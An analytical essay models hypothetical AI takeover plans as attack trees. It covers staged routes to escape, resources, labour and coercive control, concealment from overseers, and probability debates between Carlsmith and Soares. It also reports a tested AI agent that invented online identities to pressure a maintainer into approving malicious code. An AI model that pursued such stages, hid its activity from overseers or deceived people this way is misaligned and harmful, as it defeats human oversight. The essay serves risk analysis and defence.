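# Weakest-link and best-shot stages in AI takeover plans

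## Three routes to power and two ways of combining them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control that people did not grant and cannot reverse. One way to study the possibility is to write out a takeover plan from the attacker's point of view, as a sequence of stages. Each stage is an intermediate result that the plan has to reach, such as obtaining computing power. An AI system might reach a stage by spending money, breaking into computers or influencing people. At some stages any one of these routes would be enough, so a defender has to block all three. Other stages would require all three routes together, so a defender can stop the stage by blocking any one of them.

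### Misalignment and power-seeking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the research, calls an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) uses a narrower definition, which counts only unintended behaviour that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. By this definition, a trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, because its objective was right. Carlsmith compares such incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

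Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's control. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do real harm, but the system seeks power only if it tries to extend or keep its influence, for example by hacking into extra computers to improve its calculations or by resisting engineers who want to take it off the grid. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. He expects misaligned systems that plan ahead to seek it because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and cooperation from people. He cites an early OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players, trained at hide-and-seek, learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although nothing directly rewarded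 them for doing so. The game was simple and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but tells us little about how a carefully trained system would act.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some who find human extinction plausible and others who think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later, calling the original estimate highly unstable. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for a loss of control: the system is capable enough, it has a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. An analysis of takeover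 plans takes the propensity as given and covers what a power-seeking system would have to accomplish.

That choice fits some threats better than others. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) use methods that intelligence analysts apply to hacking groups to profile two kinds of AI system outside human control. One is a power-seeking agent that escapes the place where it started and gathers resources. They judged in June 2026 that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this requires but were quickly getting closer. The other is an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed and that gradually goes beyond its remit, which requires only abilities that AI already has. An attacker's plan describes the escaping agent well but the drifting one poorly, since drift can happen without any plan.

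### Money, cyber access and persuasion

A route is one of three means of gaining power.

Money means control over funds and so over whatever is for sale. Someone who cannot lift a piano hires movers.

Cyber access is the ability to use or control a computer system without its owner's permission. For example, a person might guess a housemate's password and read their e-mail.

Persuasion means changing what people choose to do by communicating with them, as when a guest talks a hotel clerk into a late checkout.

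Besides financial resources, hacking and social influence, Carlsmith's list of mechanisms includes computing power, human labour, automated infrastructure and new technology. Most of these extra items are better understood as stages, because a planner would use one of the routes to obtain them. Carlsmith notes that a system could get computing power by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing it, and could get human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. The three routes do not cover everything. A system that designed and built its own chips would be relying on engineering skill, and one that controlled weapons could rely on force.

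Some tactics could fit more than one route. A bribe changes someone's decision, but it does so through payment, so it belongs under money. Lies and threats are harder to place. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents steer one another, separates persuasion from deception and coercion. A persuaded target comes to prefer the requested action, while a coerced target acts to avoid a penalty. Deception requires separate skills, such as spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. For an attack plan, it makes sense to put all three under the persuasion route, because each depends on the decision of someone who might refuse. Anyone measuring a system's ability on this route will have to test them separately, since a system could be good at honest argument and bad at keeping up a lie.

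### AND nodes and OR nodes

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching below. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) credits Weiss with the first such threat tree, but the standard introduction is Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999). Its example is a burglar who wants to open a safe.

The goal has four branches directly below it. The burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for someone to install the safe badly. Learning the combination branches further into finding it written down and getting it from the owner, for example by bribery or eavesdropping.

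Most points in this tree are OR nodes, which an attacker reaches if anything directly below them succeeds. A burglar who can cut the safe open, for example, doesn't need the combination. Eavesdropping is an AND node, which an attacker reaches only if everything directly below it succeeds. The burglar has to listen in on a conversation, and the owner has to say the combination during it.

Schneier then marks each of the lowest points, the leaves, as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. With his illustrative markings, just two attacks on the safe survive: cutting it open and bribing the owner. Eavesdropping drops out, which means that at least one of its two steps must be impossible. (The leaves can also carry costs or probabilities, which follow rules of their own.)

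All three routes appear in this tree. The bribe is money, getting the owner to say the combination is persuasion, and cutting the safe open is the physical counterpart of cyber access, since the burglar gets in without anyone's consent. Bribing the owner or cutting the safe is enough to open it, but getting the owner to say the combination works only if someone is also listening. Persuasion is not inherently weaker, because whether a route is enough depends on the node it feeds into. If Schneier had drawn a branch in which the owner simply opens the safe for a convincing visitor, persuasion would have been enough there.

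In July 2026, a real AI agent's attack on a public open-source software project failed at an AND node. Staff at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, discovered that an agent they were testing had proposed a malicious change to the project. The attack needed both harmful code and a human maintainer's approval. Schneier (2026) relates in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the agent invented online identities to press the maintainer, who recognised the deception and refused, which made the code useless. The agent was trying to solve a test exercise, not to take over, and AISI can switch off a model's usual safety filters for such tests. It is also unclear from a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison how far the model recognised that real people were involved. According to the same statement, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet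 across 122 attempts at two exercises.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

The labels "possible" and "impossible" are too crude to describe a system that is rather good at persuasion and mediocre at hacking, and an analyst will want to know how such levels of ability combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out suitable rules in 1983 while studying the supply of public goods, which benefit a whole group, including members who did not pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good available is the sum of what individuals provide. Hirshleifer pointed out that it may instead equal the smallest individual contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

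In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian illustrates all three with a city under attack. If the city has one wall, its strength may depend on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point decides whether the city holds. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, only the best builder's effort counts.

Hirshleifer's own example of the minimum is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, it floods everyone. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount available to all, the rule is

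X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_I).

The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum. Contributions of 2, 4 and 6 yield 12 under the sum, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 6 under the best-shot rule.

Attack trees use the same arithmetic. If 1 means possible and 0 means impossible, an AND node takes the minimum of its branches and an OR node takes the maximum. The rules from economics extend this to every level between 0 and 1.

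There are also cases between the rules themselves. Hirshleifer's 1985 note ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_I x_I.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With weights of 1, ½ and 0, contributions of 2, 4 and 6 give 4, so a larger contribution partly makes up for a smaller one. Real stages of a plan may well work like this, somewhere between the pure minimum and the pure maximum.

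Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, observes that the island example has a flaw, because nothing stops an islander from building a dyke all the way round his own land. If two people split a square island into equal rectangles, each has a coast two sides long and they share a boundary one side long. Either could stay dry whatever the other did by adding a dyke along the boundary. This would cost him half as much again, but his neighbour's low dyke would no longer limit his protection. Similarly, a stage that appears to need every route may not, because there may be a way round a missing one that takes more resources.

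### From public goods to an attacker's plan

Hirshleifer applies these rules to separate parties, each of which has its own interests and may leave the work to the others. The same is true of the uses in defence economics that Sandler (2006) describes, such as sharing the burdens of an alliance and countering terrorism. In a takeover plan, the contributions are money, cyber access and persuasion, and a single planner directs all of them. Much of Hirshleifer's analysis concerns free riding, which Harrison and Hirshleifer later studied experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Those findings on free riding don't carry over, because a planner does not free-ride on itself.

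A different part of the economics does carry over. Varian also works out the best result if someone could set everyone's effort for the common benefit, which is close to the planner's position. Suppose that one more unit of development takes 1 unit of resources for money, 3 for cyber access and 5 for persuasion. Under the best-shot rule, the planner puts everything into money and uses 1 unit of resources for each unit of progress. Under the weakest-link rule, it uses 9 because it has to raise all three together, and developing one route beyond the others is wasted. This assumes that the planner knows how much each route takes and that effort reliably produces results. A planner unsure which route would work might develop several even where one would be enough.

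The second change is in who benefits. A higher dyke is good for everyone on Anarchia, whereas here the product is the attacker's success, and everyone else wants less of it. The rule therefore depends on which side a player is on. The lowest point of Varian's uneven wall decides the outcome for the citizens behind it, while the army outside can try every stretch and needs to get in only once. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models such a contest, with a weakest-link rule for the defending group and a best-shot rule for the attackers. Its attackers are still several players who can free-ride on one another, so the model is a precedent for the second change but not for the first. It also gives the attackers the best-shot rule throughout, whereas the AISI agent, which had the code but could not get the approval, faced a weakest-link rule.

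At a best-shot stage, the result depends on the planner's most developed route, the maximum of the three. At a weakest-link stage, it depends on the least developed, the minimum. An AI system with ample funds, moderate hacking ability and little talent for persuasion would be well placed at a best-shot stage because of its funds, and badly placed at a weakest-link stage because of its poor persuasion. Which stages of a takeover plan are best-shot, and which are weakest-link?

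## Drawing the plan as a tree of stages

An analyst has to decide what the stages are before asking which are best-shot and which are weakest-link. Safety engineers do similar work when they draw a fault tree, which has the same AND and OR nodes as an attack tree but has an accident at the top instead of an attacker's goal. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the method as tracing one undesired "top event" backwards to its root causes. The choice of top event determines what has to go underneath it.

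### Choosing the top event

The top event in the tree is the takeover itself, which means lasting control and not just damage. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* distinguishes two levels of advantage over humanity. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak systems attack early because each expects a stronger rival to take over first. They do catastrophic damage, but people contain them and none ends up in control. A tree with mass deaths as its top event would therefore leave out the stages needed to keep power.

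Other models put a later event at the top of the tree. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, start from a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control to such a system is not itself a catastrophe, so their tree needs extra conditions about what the system does next. Carlsmith adds a step from the permanent disempowerment of humanity to an existential catastrophe, and gives that step a probability of 95%. If the top event is the AI gaining control, an analyst doesn't have to settle the moral question of whether that would be a catastrophe.

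The top event should also specify who loses control and for how long. In Carlsmith's version, practically all of humanity loses control permanently, whether to one system or many. A plan to take over a single country would need less at nearly every stage, and outsiders might still reverse the takeover.

### Five stages and one condition

A stage should be a result that every version of the plan has to reach. "Tricking an engineer into releasing the system" is a poor candidate, because a system could get out in some other way. It belongs lower down, as one branch of an OR node. "Running outside the developer's control" is better because it leaves open how the system got there. Applied to the top event, this test gives five stages:

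1. **Running outside the developer's control.** The developer can no longer stop or change the system by its usual means.
2. **Obtaining funds and computing power.** The system can pay for what it needs and has enough hardware to keep running and take on more work.
3. **Obtaining labour.** People or machines do the physical tasks that the system cannot do through a computer.
4. **Controlling institutions and physical systems that can coerce.** The system can make unwilling people comply, for example through a police force or an electricity supply.
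5. **Holding that control against correction.** People who know what has happened try to undo it, and fail.

The order of the stages is loose. A system might earn money before it leaves its developer's control, and it could use early funds to hire people who then earn it more money.

The stage of running outside the developer's control has to cover more than escape. Sotala lists reasons why people might release a system on purpose, including profit, crime, ethical conviction, desperation and confidence that it is safe. He also describes a system that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Nobody is really controlling that system, even though it is still on the company's computers.

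Holding control also requires more than surviving. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could remove it only by an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet. Its developer would have permanently lost control of it, but the system would not have taken over, because backups don't enable it to make anyone do anything.

Some imagined plans are much shorter. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, considers a system that designs microscopic machines, which spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes the main obstacle is how well the system can think. The plan would still need some physical work, which he expects a system could hire people to do over the internet, but it would skip control of institutions. For anyone who takes this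 possibility seriously, it belongs on a separate branch near the top of the tree, because it doesn't fit the five stages.

Every stage except holding control also requires concealment. Carlsmith points out that seeking power is harder once people have noticed and are trying to stop it. The system has to stay hidden while it gets money, and again while it gets labour, so concealment is never finished and isn't a stage of its own. In the tree, it is an extra branch under each of the four stages that require it, joined to the rest by an AND node. Barrett and Baum avoid redrawing a recurring group of nodes like this by drawing it once as a module and then referring to it by a letter.

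A system that has escaped has to hide its activity, but if its owners released it on purpose, everyone can see the activity and it has to hide only its aim. Even people who discover the danger may not act on it. In Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario, people know that letting AI systems run things is risky, but they carry on because the systems are profitable and useful. Carlsmith suggests that a system might at some point operate openly, with some human support. The condition should therefore be that nobody who is both able and willing to stop the system finds out in time. It no longer applies once the system is holding control against correction, because by then its opponents know.

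The analyst can stop splitting a stage once it is clear which of money, cyber access and persuasion could achieve each result, and what evidence would bear on that. Splitting further would list particular methods, which change quickly and would help an attacker more than someone deciding what to defend. Some branches will still be missing. A forgotten alternative under an OR node makes the plan look harder than it is, while a forgotten requirement under an AND node makes it look easier. Barrett and Baum allow for forgotten alternatives by adding a catch-all "other" branch to many of their OR nodes. I know of no equally simple remedy for forgotten requirements.

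### How published models divide the problem

Barrett and Baum's tree has two branches directly below the catastrophe, and both have to occur. A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and it then acts unsafely. Each branch divides into three conditions, which makes six in all:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed" AI that can start this process.
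- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If any of these is missing, there is no catastrophe. Further down the tree, most nodes are ORs. For instance, people might build the seed AI by copying a human brain or by inventing a new design. Copying a brain is itself an AND node, because it requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result.

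Barrett and Baum did not always know which kind of node to draw. For example, some researchers think safety measures built in before launch could be enough, while others think people would also have to guide the system as it improves. Barrett and Baum label such nodes "AND/OR?" and suggest calculating the result both ways, perhaps assigning a probability to each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes much the same difficulty ten years later, with both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters still in dispute.

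A node is easy to get wrong even without such disputes. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. The AND version must be right, because they define containment as any measure that keeps the system from gaining a decisive advantage, and one working measure would be enough.

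The main limitation of this tree for analysing takeover plans is that it mostly covers what people do or fail to do. In the tree, the system has its decisive advantage once containment fails, so all five stages fall within that one condition. The tree does not show how the system gets money, labour or control of institutions.

Sotala's model is closer to a menu than a tree. Each scenario takes one option under each of several headings, which cover how large the system's advantage is, how it became capable, how it gained autonomy, how capable it must be before it acts against people, and whether there is one system or several. His "classic takeover" combines a decisive advantage with an intelligence explosion and an escape, whereas the gradual takeover involves many systems that people released for economic reasons.

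In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala argues that defenders have to deal with every pathway, because any one of them might be enough. He gives four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage. Three are sudden: software catches up with plentiful hardware, machines design ever faster machines, or an AI designs ever smarter AIs. In the fourth, society hands over power gradually. This is a good argument for treating the decisive-advantage node as an OR, but it does not make the whole plan an OR, since a system with a decisive advantage in ability would still need the autonomy to use it.

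Many threat models start instead from what a system can do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several, which highlight abilities such as deception, programming and long-term planning. TakeOverBench, a website run by the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI, turns this approach into a tree of sorts. It matches public benchmarks to a published list of nine dangerous capabilities and links those to four takeover scenarios. Any one scenario would be enough for a takeover, but each requires all of its capabilities.

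The sets differ greatly in size. TakeOverBench lists seven capabilities for a takeover using weapons of mass destruction, six for one using persuasion and three for one in which AI systems in powerful positions collude. For a takeover by self-improvement, it lists only the ability to develop AI. That capability covers only the start of the scenario. In the narrative on TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, the improvements lead to autonomy, resources and influence in later stages.

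The persuasion scenario's list of capabilities includes cyber-offence and an AI's ability to spread copies of itself, so a scenario named after one route may depend on another. It is unclear how far to trust any of these lists, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no agreement among experts on which combination of capabilities a loss of control would require. A capability is also only a means of reaching a stage, so a system might be very persuasive and still have nobody working for it.

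### Carlsmith's six conditions and Soares's reply

Carlsmith puts a single AND node at the top, with six conditions below it. He estimates each condition's probability assuming that all the earlier conditions hold, so he can multiply the probabilities. Soares later gave his own quick estimates for the same six conditions.

| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 85% |
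| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of practically all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
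| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Low and high estimates for the conditions moved his answer between about 1% and about 40%.

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this with a model Soares published in 2022, in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. His 2021 comments contain an example of this reasoning. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is technically fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are competent. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, though Soares stresses that the numbers are not his. The chance of survival is 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60, or 22.5%, and the chance of ruin is 77.5%.

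If A, B and C are the three things that have to go right, there are two ways to write this down:

safety = A and B and C

ruin = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

The two lines are equivalent, because safety fails exactly when at least one of its requirements fails. Their probabilities also agree, although adding the three failure probabilities gives 50% + 25% + 40% = 115%, which is impossible. The sum is too large because a case in which two or three requirements fail is counted two or three times.

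The same conversion works on Carlsmith's argument. If catastrophe needs all six conditions, humanity avoids it if any one of them fails. Carlsmith wrote this version too, partly to check whether the gloomy wording had affected his estimates, and estimated about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was not reassured, because the new version has the same structure as the old one. He wanted Carlsmith to compare an argument in which catastrophe needs many things with one in which survival needs many things.

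Calling AI risk "disjunctive" or "conjunctive" is therefore no evidence of how high it is. Ten requirements that each have a 99% chance of being met will all be met about 90% of the time. The risk depends on whether each supposed requirement really is one, and how likely it is to be met. Carlsmith questions whether Soares's example lists real requirements, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Soares similarly objects to Carlsmith that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it did not look attractive. Carlsmith accepts that such cases exist and would add a percentage point or two for them, but he doubts that they make up close to half of the risk.

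In the table, Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and two conditions account for a factor of more than five: how hard it is to build safe systems, and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into total disempowerment. The disagreement about the second condition is largely about whether people could and would correct the problem after such a disaster. Soares thinks that few systems would be capable of doing that much damage without also being capable of killing everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, and cites the world's failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith replies that if an AI system killed 50 million people before being stopped, the backlash could include research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. However, he was considering a higher estimate for this condition.

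Neither of them settles the question, but it is a question about the world, so evidence could help answer it, unlike the question of whether to draw an AND or an OR at the top of the tree.

### Too many steps and too many alternatives

Most of Carlsmith's conditions concern whether anyone builds and deploys a power-seeking system in the first place. The takeover plan falls mainly under the step from major damage to disempowerment, to which he gives 40%. Suppose that an analyst replaced this step with the five stages. To arrive at 40% again, the stages would need an average probability of about 83% each, because 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.4. An analyst who felt unsure and wrote down 50% for each would get 3%. (The match is rough, because a system that has done a trillion dollars of damage may already have passed some of the stages.)

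This is the multiple-stage error. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

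The 2% might have been reasonable in 2015, when Trump's success would have surprised many people. Silver's mistake was to use 50% for the later stages too, since a candidate who has already won four times is probably stronger than he first seemed. Arbital adds that people find it hard to revise their views far enough when they only imagine a surprising success. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Some stages may also be avoidable. The final stage was supposed to be a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

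Soares warns that if people give each of *n* steps a probability of about 50%, their answer will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares noticed that the number of steps affected his own answer too, since his estimates multiply to 77% for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument but only 69% for the six-step version.

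Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, goes too far in recommending that people give up this style of reasoning altogether. Carlsmith replies that some events do have many requirements, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecast with only one or two steps can hide requirements, even though a long one can exaggerate them. Carlsmith's own three-step version also comes to about 5%, but this is weak evidence because he deliberately kept his estimates consistent. People may also err in the other direction by failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, a claim van Gelder (2016) discusses in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. If ten such events each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only 35%.

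Carlsmith suggests looking for whatever makes the steps succeed together and making it a separate condition. In Trump's case, this might have been that he was an unusually effective campaigner. In a takeover plan, an obvious candidate is the system's general capability. If the system has escaped, made money and recruited people without anyone stopping it, it is probably very capable or facing poor defences, and either would help it at the next stage. But the later stages may also be harder. Taking control of an army is more difficult than renting a computer, and more people would resist. The analyst has to imagine a system that has got through the earlier stages and ask how it would fare against the opposition it would then face.

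Analysts are prone to the opposite error at an OR node. In the online post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD observes that slightly overestimating each of many alternatives can produce a very large total. Suppose a plan could succeed in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one works is about 18%. If the analyst puts each at 5%, only three percentage points too high, the answer rises to 40%. TFD notes that people usually just say the case is disjunctive without doing this calculation explicitly, and the overestimate goes unnoticed.

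Overlap between alternatives can make the problem worse. Sotala says that his four ways of gaining a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive and can build on one another, so they are not four independent chances. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about Soares's scenarios. He finds it harder to see how a system could gain a decisive advantage through persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons without also having almost unlimited hacking ability. If he is right, those three alternatives share a requirement. If the chance of such hacking ability is then 10%, the three together have at most a 10% chance of success, however many variations the analyst adds.

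As TFD says, this criticism applies to a disjunctive argument only when someone has overestimated the alternatives. Soares could answer that unlimited hacking is just one item on his list, which also includes advanced biotechnology and future discoveries in physics. Each alternative should be judged by whether it would still be plausible if all the others had failed.

### Minimal attacks in a small tree

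A finished tree can contain many versions of the plan, and it helps to reduce them to the essential ones. A minimal attack is a set of successes that is enough to complete the plan, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. Fault-tree analysts call it a minimal cut set, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* defines as the smallest combination of failures that causes the top event. "Smallest" here means that no part can be removed, so a minimal attack can have three parts even if another has two.

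Take a fragment of the takeover plan in which a system has to obtain computing power and labour without being discovered. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it can get computing power through money or cyber access, and labour through money or persuasion. Let M, C and P stand for success with money, cyber access and persuasion, and let H stand for staying hidden. The tree is then

(M or C) and (M or P) and H.

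To find the minimal attacks, choose one option from each bracket and add H. There are four ways to do this:

- M for computing power and M for labour, which gives {M, H}
- M for computing power and P for labour, which gives {M, P, H}
- C for computing power and M for labour, which gives {C, M, H}
- C for computing power and P for labour, which gives {C, P, H}

Next, we remove any set that contains a smaller one. {M, P, H} and {C, M, H} both contain {M, H}, so each includes a success the system does not need. Two minimal attacks remain, {M, H} and {C, P, H}, and both require concealment. While staying hidden, the system can either pay for everything or do without money if it is good at both hacking and persuasion.

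This result assumes that M means having enough money for both purposes. If a system could afford computers but not wages, the analyst should split M into M₁, money for computing power, and M₂, money for labour. All four combinations are then minimal, because {M₁, M₂, H} is no longer a subset of any of the others.

The same choice has a much larger effect on the full plan. Leaving concealment aside, suppose that any of the three routes is enough at each of the five stages. If success with a route at one stage guarantees success with it at every other stage, there are three minimal attacks: money alone, cyber access alone and persuasion alone. If the system has to succeed separately at each stage, there are 3⁵ = 243. If one of the five stages instead needs all three routes, there are 81 minimal attacks when successes are separate and only one, which requires money, cyber access and persuasion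 together, when they are shared.

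## Deciding how the routes combine at a stage

An analyst can find out how the routes combine at a stage by imagining an AI system that lacks some of them. The analyst first supposes that the system has only one of the three routes, at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and asks whether that route could produce the result. If each route would be enough alone, the stage is best-shot. Otherwise, the analyst removes one route at a time and asks whether the remaining two would be enough. If no pair is enough, the stage is weakest-link.

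### The zeroing test

Suppose a visitor wants to get into a building with three entrances. One requires a ticket, one has a computer-controlled lock and one has a guard. Buying a ticket, hacking the lock or persuading the guard would each work, so getting in is a best-shot problem. If the building has a single entrance with all three obstacles, the visitor needs a ticket, a way through the lock and the guard's consent. Lacking any one of these keeps the visitor out, so getting in is a weakest-link problem.

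Routes can also combine in ways that mix "and" with "or". Let M, C and P again stand for success with money, cyber access and persuasion. If all three together can complete a stage, and an extra route never does harm, there are only eight patterns, counting patterns that differ only by swapping routes as one. The last column of the table gives the result for a system with levels of 9 in money, 4 in cyber access and 1 in persuasion, taking the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and".

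| What is enough | In symbols | Result for 9, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one route (best-shot) | M or C or P | 9 |
| Either of two particular routes | M or C | 9 |
| One particular route | M | 9 |
| One particular route, or the other two together | M or (C and P) | 9 |
| Any two routes | (M and C) or (M and P) or (C and P) | 4 |
| One particular route with either of the others | M and (C or P) | 4 |
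| Two particular routes together | M and C | 4 |
| All three routes together (weakest-link) | M and C and P | 1 |

In the "any two" pattern, the result depends on the second most developed route. For example, a reception desk might require any two of a ticket, an entry on the computer's guest list and a member of staff who will vouch for the visitor. This pattern is easy to mistake for one of the extremes because no single route is enough, as at a weakest-link stage, and none is essential, as at a best-shot stage. For the system in the table, the second most developed route is cyber access, so neither gaining more money nor losing its small talent for persuasion would change the result.

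The answers depend on what zero means. It makes sense to let zero persuasion mean that the system can make an ordinary request but cannot change a reluctant person's mind. If placing an order with a shop counted as persuasion, a system with none could not buy anything, and money would never be enough. Similarly, a system with zero cyber access can still use computers with permission, and one with zero money has nothing to spend.

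### Weaker-link and better-shot stages

Yes-or-no answers leave out how much each route contributes. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, observe that pure weakest-link and best-shot cases are uncommon among the problems countries face together, and they describe two milder kinds. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the largest effect, but larger contributions still add something. In pest control, for example, a country gets some benefit from doing more than its neighbours. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but the others have some value. For example, the world had two polio vaccines, Salk's and Sabin's, and the second-best effort still did some good.

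Arce and Sandler illustrate the difference with two countries that contribute a total of two units. In one of their weaker-link examples, the benefit is 4 if each country provides one unit and 3 if one country provides both. In their better-shot example, the benefit is 6 if each provides one and 7 if one provides both. Under the pure weakest-link rule, a country acting alone would achieve nothing.

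The stages of a takeover plan probably fall between the extremes too, because each stage bundles many tasks, some of which any one route could accomplish while others require several. Partial progress by one route can also reduce how much the system needs from another, just as a job applicant who has seen the questions in advance needs less charm at the interview. A stage can also partly succeed, since a system that gets half the computing power it wanted may still be able to use it.

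### A formula for the cases in between

Economists cover the whole range with the constant-elasticity formula:

F = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + w₃x₃^r)^(1/r).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the levels of the three routes, and F is the result at the stage. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one and reflect each route's importance. The exponent r determines how far a strong route can make up for a weak one. The name comes from the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily a producer switches between inputs when their relative prices change.

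Statisticians call this formula the power mean (Jones 2010, *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*). It equals the weighted average when r = 1, and it approaches the minimum as r falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as r rises towards infinity. Setting r = 0 would mean dividing by zero, but as r approaches 0, F approaches the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted levels is the cube root of their product. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley 2007) uses a version of the formula for public goods, with r below 1 for weaker-link goods and above 1 for better-shot ones.

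For levels of 9, 4 and 1 with equal weights, setting r = −1 gives

F = 3 / (1/9 + 1/4 + 1/1) ≈ 2.20.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, and then doubles either the strongest route or the weakest.

| r | Levels 9, 4, 1 | Strongest doubled: 18, 4, 1 | Weakest doubled: 9, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 3.48 |
| 0 | 3.30 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
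| 1 | 4.67 | 7.67 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.72 | 10.66 | 5.80 |
| Maximum | 9.00 | 18.00 | 9.00 |

At r = −1, doubling the system's money improves the result by 4%, and doubling its persuasion by 58%. At r = 2, doubling its money improves the result by 87%, and doubling its persuasion by less than 2%.

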